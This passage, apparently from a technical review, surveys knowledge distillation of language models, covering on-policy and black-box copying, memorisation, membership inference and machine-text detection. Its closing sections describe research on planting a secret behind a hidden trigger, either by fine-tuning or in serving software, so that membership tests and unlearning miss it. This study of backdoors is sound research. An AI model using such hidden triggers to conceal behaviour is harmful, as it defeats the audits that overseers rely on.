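Probabilities also seem to help most where the next token is uncertain. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) sorted web text by how uncertain a language model was about each next token. On each portion, they trained one copy of a small GPT-2 model on the actual next tokens and another on the probabilities of a larger GPT-2. The copy trained on probabilities always reached the same validation loss in fewer steps, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. Both copies were trained on the same prefixes, but the actual tokens were written by people rather than sampled from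 the larger model, so the experiment did not test copying from sampled text.

Xie and colleagues also prove that, for simple models such as logistic regression, both kinds of training lead to the same final solution. Probabilities only make the learner's estimates less noisy during training, as the last section's variance argument suggests. The theorem does not cover large networks. If they behaved the same way, a copier with only text would need more examples and training but would not end up with a worse student.

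Older experiments found a similar pattern. In 2016, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced sequence-level distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's complete outputs. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with training on full probabilities for four tasks. Training on probabilities gave better scores for describing data records (46.2 against 45.5), summarising news articles (33.7 against 32.3) and translating from English to Romanian (21.5 against 21.2). These scores measure overlap with reference texts. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the students trained on probabilities learned from sampled outputs, while the others learned from outputs that a search had selected as highly probable.

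In the fourth task, dialogue, the student trained on probabilities scored 3.5, while the student trained on text scored 4.2. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. Dialogue allows many different replies, and a small student that tries to cover them all may spread its probability over poor ones as well. Training with two other measures of distance, one based on total variation distance, raised the score to 4.7 or more with the same teacher, so the low score was due to the objective, not the information in the probabilities. Both of these measures require the student to generate text during training.

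### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a way to reduce the exposure bias explained in the previous section.

The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of the answer. If the student gave a token it wrote probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the log ratio is log2(0.1/0.4), or -2 bits, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8 instead, the log ratio is +1 bit and training makes the token more likely.

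The reverse KL divergence is the average of the negative of this log ratio over the student's own draws. It swaps the roles of teacher and student in the usual formula. Minimizing one divergence can produce a different student than minimizing the other. Suppose the teacher chooses equally between two replies and the student always gives the first. The usual KL divergence is infinite because the student can never produce the second reply, but the reverse divergence is 1 bit.

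The two directions of KL divergence also require different access to the teacher. A copier can reduce the usual divergence using only the teacher's samples. To reduce the reverse divergence directly, the copier needs the teacher's probabilities for strings the student has chosen. The teacher scores these strings and does not have to generate any text. An interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the teacher has just written does not directly provide these scores.

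#### Whose text should the student learn from?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, gave every student the teacher's full distributions and varied whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Their main experiments used a Llama student with 1 billion parameters and tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. With the usual KL divergence, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for both sources of text. With the reverse divergence, it ranged from 35% to 72% and was higher when students trained on their own text. Training on their own text also helped students with harder versions of the arithmetic task under either divergence.

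The prefixes in these experiments always ran through complete answers. The results therefore suggest that who wrote an answer often matters little, but they do not suggest that a student can learn without answers, as the students with GSM8K prompts had to do.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student has to keep writing new text as it improves. In the alternative method, the student writes all its answers before training starts and the teacher scores them once. This did better than standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of models and trained up to 11.4 times as fast. On competition mathematics problems, the score of a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 44.9% with the standard method and to 57.4% with the fixed answers. Its teacher scored 62.1%.

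The advantage tends to be largest when the two models start far apart. In that Qwen3 pair, teacher and student shared an average of 62.5% of their 64 most probable tokens at each position. In a pair of Nvidia's Nemotron models that shared 89%, both methods reached 74.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a student far from its teacher writes longer and stranger answers as training continues, until it reaches prefixes where the teacher's probabilities are no longer useful. But replacing the student's fixed answers with the teacher's made the results worse in both pairs they tested. This agrees with what Piskorz and colleagues found for the reverse divergence, which these experiments also used.

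### Substitutes that need only text

On-policy distillation normally needs token probabilities, which many interfaces do not provide. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced them with grades based on written criteria. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's, writes 4 to 12 criteria, and assigns each a number of points. It then grades every student answer against these criteria without being told who wrote it. An answer that earns 17 of 22 possible points gets a reward of 0.77. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to write answers with high rewards.

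The comparison below uses the same training problems throughout. The student is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the teacher is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. Each score is an average over four mathematics competitions.

| Training method | What the teacher provides | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.6% | 0% |
| Training on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% | 4% |
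| Standard on-policy distillation | Token probabilities | 32.8% | 42% |
| On-policy grading | Text | 45.9% | 74% |

In this experiment, training on token probabilities worked far better than training on the teacher's solutions, the reverse of the GSM8K result. But the comparison again changed both the training signal and the prefixes, because the probabilities were for answers the student wrote, while the teacher wrote the solutions. Together, the two experiments show that neither kind of output is always better for transferring skill.

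Hong and colleagues also tested how well each signal identifies correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer by the student, the grading scores the correct one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's log-probability does so 35% of the time, which is below chance. A fluent but wrong argument can be more typical of the teacher's writing than a correct argument in an unfamiliar style. As the graded student became more accurate, the teacher's log-probability for its answers fell. The student was gaining the teacher's skill but becoming a worse copy under the 1994 definition, because its distribution was moving away from the teacher's.

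The method needs only text, but that text includes the teacher's evaluations of answers the student has written. The teacher therefore still evaluates strings the student chose, but for quality instead of probability.

Another approach needs only the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains the student as the generator of a GAN, with the teacher's answers as the real data, so the student learns to write answers that the discriminator misclassifies as the teacher's. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students trained on its answers to 200,000 prompts.

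OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored answers to 500 new prompts. A Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary training on the teacher's answers and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. The teacher scored 51.7, less than the student trained with the discriminator, so the score evidently does not measure how close a student is to the teacher's distribution. The student with ordinary training shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the student trained with the discriminator did, but scored lower. The discriminator has to keep learning during training. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit its weaknesses and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

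The benefit depends on the task. When Hong and colleagues tried this method with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, their student's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%, while training on graded answers raised it to 65.0%. A discriminator can reward an answer for resembling the teacher's even if the mathematics is wrong.

Even a very simple discriminator can pick up information that ordinary training misses. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), the discriminator receives only eight features of each answer, such as its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A student trained on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1 won 79% of its decided comparisons with the original model. Further training with the discriminator's reward raised this to 86%.

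### Copying in practice

When outsiders distil a reasoning model, the new model usually learns from text alone. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with first showing, in 2025, how well this works. DeepSeek selected reasoning texts written by its model R1 and trained several small open models on them directly. It owned R1 and could have used its token probabilities, but it did not need them to transfer R1's reasoning skill.

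Training on text has practical advantages. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that probabilities from proprietary models are often unavailable, and that models from different families divide text into tokens differently. If "twelve" is one token for the teacher and two for the student, their next-token distributions cover different sets of tokens. Text avoids this problem because it can be divided into the student's own tokens. *SODA* (2026) describes training on the teacher's answers as the standard starting point for copying models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

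In the usual procedure, the teacher writes reasoning and an answer for questions whose answers are already known, and the student is trained only on the texts that reach the right answer. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the other 40% of its texts are discarded. This is rejection sampling, so the student learns the teacher's distribution conditioned on a correct answer rather than an exact copy of the teacher. A student that learned this distribution perfectly would be more accurate than its teacher.

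Developers with full access to a teacher also use its probabilities. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade-2 using on-policy distillation, with a model specialized in mathematics as the teacher. Hong and colleagues report that the method has become common among recent open reasoning models.

A student that learns from text may also pick up unwanted habits. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) concerns small models that carry out tasks on websites, where the useful part of the teacher's output is the choice of what to click or answer. The text also contains the teacher's phrasing and tone, which are hard for a small student to predict, so part of its training goes into imitating style. Piskorz and colleagues found that students pick up less of this style when they generate the training text themselves and minimise the reverse divergence, but this again requires the teacher's probabilities.

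## What a copied model's likelihoods are needed for

An autoregressive student can compute the probability it assigns to any text, but these probabilities can be far from the teacher's even when the student's answers are just as good.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Many interfaces have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A student that learned perfectly from text sampled this way would write acceptable answers, since it would pick the most likely token even more often than the teacher does at T = 1. But its probabilities would be wrong, and the errors multiply over a passage. If ten tokens in a row are each the most likely of three with these probabilities, the passage has probability 0.006 under the teacher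 and 0.086 under the student. If all ten are the least likely, the student's probability for the passage is about four million times too low.

A copier who knows the temperature can undo this distortion, in this example by taking square roots of the student's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Top-k sampling never outputs the tokens it removes, so the copier cannot recover their probabilities from the text. With k = 2, the student would learn probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%.

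### Whose probabilities each use needs

| Use | Quantity computed | Whose probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing code, producing training data | None, only text | Nobody's |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | Log-probability of answers the student wrote | The student's |
| Scoring candidate answers | Log-probability of each candidate | The student's |
| Measuring memorisation | Probability of a passage given its opening | The teacher's |
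| Testing whether a text was in the teacher's training data | Average log-probability per token | The teacher's |
| Recognising the teacher's writing | Log-probability of each token | The teacher's |
| Lossless compression of the teacher's text | Code length, -log2 of the text's probability | The teacher's |
| Checking which model an interface serves | Ratio of two models' probabilities for its replies | The teacher's |

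These are the standard methods, and some have substitutes that need only text. For example, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test for whether a text was in a model's training data. The test samples continuations of the text and measures how much they overlap with the real one, without using any probabilities.

Reinforcement learning needs only the student's own probabilities for the answers it writes. If an update raises an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the relevant ratio of new to old probability is 1.5, whatever probability the teacher would give. On-policy distillation is an exception because its reward is computed from the teacher's probabilities.

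Scoring candidate answers also depends on the student's skill, not its fidelity to the teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on text that a 12-billion-parameter teacher had written by greedy decoding, the low-temperature limit. Their baseline was the same small model trained on real web text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the student scored 56.7% and the baseline 51.9%. On Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a gap, they scored 57.5% and 55.7%. Both tests use the model's own probabilities for given words, so those probabilities were still useful for scoring answers after training on greedy text.

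### Compression and model identity

A compression program can use a model's probabilities to encode text. If it uses a student's probabilities to encode text that the teacher generated, the average extra length, compared with using the teacher's own probabilities, is the KL divergence between the two. For the student that Nie and colleagues trained on the teacher's solutions, the divergence on Wikipedia text was about 0.7 bits per token. Decompressing a file that was encoded with the teacher's probabilities requires exactly the same probabilities, because one discrepancy can garble everything after it.

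To check whether an interface serves the teacher or some rival model, one can add up log2(teacher's probability / rival's probability) over the tokens of its replies. If the teacher wrote the replies, the average per token is the KL divergence of the rival from the teacher. If that divergence is 0.1 bits, 200 tokens typically give a likelihood ratio of about a million to one in the teacher's favour.

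Replacing the teacher's probabilities with a student's lowers this average by the student's divergence from the teacher. If the student diverged by 0.04 bits per token, the average would fall to 0.06 bits, and the test would still work with more text. If it diverged by 0.7 bits, the replies would look like the rival's. The student therefore helps only if it diverges less from the teacher than the rival does.

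*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, addresses a related question: whether a model is a student of a particular teacher. It compares Llama models trained on a Qwen teacher's reasoning with Llama models trained on reference answers. A score based on a single text barely separated the two groups, but pooling scores over a whole set of texts separated populations of 50 models without error. Students trained on paraphrases of the teacher's text fell between the groups, and the test could classify them only with new comparison models that were also trained on paraphrases.

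### The probability of extracting a passage

A language model has memorised a passage, in the usual sense, if it continues the passage's opening with the exact original text. The traditional test uses greedy decoding and gives a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced it with a probability. If the model produces the right continuation with probability p in one attempt, then it does so at least once in n independent attempts with probability

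1 - (1 - p)^n.

In one example, the model Pythia 12B receives the first 50 tokens of a training passage and has to produce the next 50. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gets the first 36 right. The correct 37th token is only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one and never recovers. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so 14 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it. By the greedy test, however, the model has not memorised the passage.

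The chain rule gives p in a single pass, without running those attempts, once the token probabilities are adjusted for the sampling rule. Estimating the 16.2% from generated text with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 500 generations. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the same product of token probabilities to measure memorisation of books such as *The Great Gatsby* in models whose weights are public.

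A student's probabilities have to be very accurate to replace the teacher's in this product. If the student's probability for each of the 50 tokens were 5% too low, p would fall from 16.2% to 1.2%, and the expected number of attempts would rise from 6 to 80.

In practice the discrepancy is much larger, because students do not memorise most of what their teachers memorised. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher and the baseline on the same million web texts, then trained one student to match the teacher's probabilities on those texts. Using the greedy test, they found 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student had memorised 18 of these (0.9%), and another student, trained on the teacher's greedy text, had memorised 50.

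The first student had memorised 706 texts, but the teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676 of them too. Those 676 tended to be repetitive and predictable. Measuring the student would therefore mostly identify passages that models of this family memorise easily, and would miss almost everything particular to the teacher.

### Testing for training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest test scores the text by its average log-probability per token, which tends to be higher for texts the model trained on. Researchers measure such tests by the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

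If an interface returns only text, one can estimate the model's probabilities by sampling. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, sampled 100 next words at each position and gave partial credit for words close in meaning to the actual one. The resulting average log-probability was a weak signal of whether a text was in Pythia 6.9B's training data, with an AUC between 55% and 62% depending on the text's length. A refined score, which measures how the likelihood changes after different kinds of preceding text, raised the AUC to about 85%. With ten samples per word, the refined score had an AUC of 91% for GPT-5-Chat, 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

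The refined score needs three likelihoods, so scoring a 25-word text takes 750 queries at ten samples per word. A model that reported its probabilities would need three passes. The score also needs correctly labelled examples of training and non-training texts. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled 6 of the 14 examples, the AUC fell to 49%.

#### Substitutes in membership tests

A substitute model can reduce the need for the teacher's probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PETAL, a test that uses an open model to learn how a token's probability relates to how similar in meaning that token is to the one a model generates. It then applies this relation to text from the target model. The paper reports that PETAL is about as accurate as tests that read the target's probabilities. Niu and colleagues found weaker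 results for PETAL, with average AUCs of 62% to 67%, compared with 82% to 85% for their own method on the same texts. PETAL still needs text from the target, so the open model does not replace it.

A distilled student is a more complete substitute. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) randomly split a set of instructions and answers, fine-tuned teachers on one half and trained students with the other, so information about the first half could reach a student only through its teacher. The membership test that worked best on the students, which corrects a text's likelihood using a reference model, had an AUC of 98% on a GPT-2 teacher and averaged about 68% on that teacher's largest students. Guessing gives 50%, so the students kept a little over a third of the teacher's margin above chance.

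Smaller students kept less information about the teacher's data. Students trained on the teacher's text tended to reveal more than others at low false-alarm rates, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to private sentences in the teacher's output. These results show that copying can leak a teacher's data, but also that a negative result on the student is poor evidence about the teacher.

### Recognising machine-written text

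Many detectors of machine-written text compute the log-probability of each token under a scoring model. Ideally the scoring model is the one suspected of generating the text, but that model's probabilities are usually unavailable, so the detector uses a substitute.

Detection improves considerably when the substitute model is closer to the commercial one. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.893 for a standard detector with an unmodified open model. Fine-tuning the open model on text from a commercial model, a simple form of distillation, gave 0.923. Reconstructing the commercial model's distribution from its most probable tokens gave 0.930, but the interface used for this no longer returns those probabilities. The paper's own method stores examples of the commercial model's text, looks up similar contexts at each position, and blends the tokens that followed them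 into the open model's predictions. It averaged 0.990 across eight commercial models, using only their text.

There is also evidence that a poorly matched substitute model can be good enough. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) describes a detector that learns from labelled examples and uses token probabilities from an open model with only half a billion parameters. The paper reports an AUC only 3 to 7 points lower for text from closed models than for text from open ones. The training matters because a substitute's raw likelihood can be useless. On human news articles that GPT-4o had polished, raw likelihood had an AUC of 0.44, worse than guessing, while a version of the trained detector reached 0.997.

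*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2025) also presents a detector for cases where the model scoring the text may differ from the one that generated it. The detector tracks how the improbability of successive tokens rises and falls, and compares this pattern with reference patterns from human and machine text.

Most of these figures measure how well methods tell machine text from human text, which is easier than recognising one particular teacher. Wong and colleagues' method correctly identified which of a fixed list of models had written a text 84% of the time.

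### When likelihood and generation disagree

Liu and colleagues explain that extraction depends on how probable a passage is, while a membership test depends on how much training on the passage raised its probability. If a famous sentence has probability 0.5 in a model that trained on it and 0.4 in one that did not, it is easy to extract, but its probability is weak evidence of training. If training raises a passage's probability from 10^-12 to 10^-6, the evidence is strong, but extraction would take about a million attempts. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found that raw likelihood tracked extraction fairly well, while scores corrected for a text's difficulty tracked it less closely.

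Distillation can produce similar disagreements. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, membership tests worked best on creative writing and brainstorming, while verbatim memorisation was highest for classification and for questions answered from a given text. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher consults confidential records. The student's probabilities on its own newly generated answers revealed which records the teacher had used, even when its likelihoods for fixed reference answers showed little.

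Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the disagreement can be extreme in both directions. They consider tests that use only the probabilities a model gives along the passage itself, including the usual likelihood scores.

#### Memorised but hard to extract

Suppose a secret has four tokens from a vocabulary of 16. A model that was not trained on the secret gives each token probability 1/16. The constructed model divides its probability equally among four tokens at each step, the correct one and three random decoys. The secret's probability rises from 1/65,536 to 1/256, so anyone who knows the secret can see that training made it far more likely. But 255 other strings are equally probable, so someone who does not know the secret and has 16 guesses will find it one time in 16.

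Che and colleagues trained Pythia-410m on data with this structure. A likelihood test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but lists of 16 guesses recovered only one secret in 16.

This result depends on counting guesses. The model would still write the four-token secret about once in 256 draws, so by the measure of Hayes and colleagues the secret would be extractable within a few hundred attempts. This objection weakens as secrets get longer. A 40-token secret is one of about 10^24 equally probable strings, although each correct token is still four times as probable as before.

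#### Extractable but invisible to likelihood tests

The second model behaves exactly like one that never encountered the secret, except that it outputs the full secret after a reserved trigger. The trigger does not appear in the passage, so the passage's likelihood is unchanged.

Che and colleagues approximated this model by fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The fine-tuned models produced the secret in at least 98% of attempts when prompted with the trigger, but never when prompted with the passage's own opening. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best standard membership test detected 8% to 23% of secrets that were one or two tokens long. It detected at least 94% of 16-token secrets, because the models had also learned to predict each part of the secret from the part before it. A test that trains its own comparison models detected the secrets at every length.

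That test failed too, doing no better than guessing, when Che and colleagues left the base model unchanged and added the trigger to the software that serves it. The trigger still always returned the secret.

Deleting secrets from a fine-tuned model had a similar problem. The researchers planted one secret behind a trigger and another in plain text, then applied a standard unlearning method until the model passed a check that it had forgotten both. On Pythia, extraction of the plain-text secret fell from 92% to 2%, but the trigger still produced the hidden secret 81% of the time.

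#### What the constructions assume

The invisible secret requires someone who controls how the model is trained or served. Adding documents to another developer's training data is not enough, because if the model also trains on the passage, the passage's likelihood rises and ordinary tests detect it. Fine-tuning only weakened the likelihood signal, by a factor of 8 to 19 for two-token secrets and about 2 for twelve-token ones, whereas in the theorem the signal is exactly zero. The experiments with decoys show that a network can learn such a distribution when the training data contain it, but it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces one.

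A copier can miss the secret in the same way. When the trigger is in the serving software, the unchanged base model produces every reply to an ordinary prompt. A student could therefore match all of the teacher's probabilities on those prompts and still contain no information about the secret.
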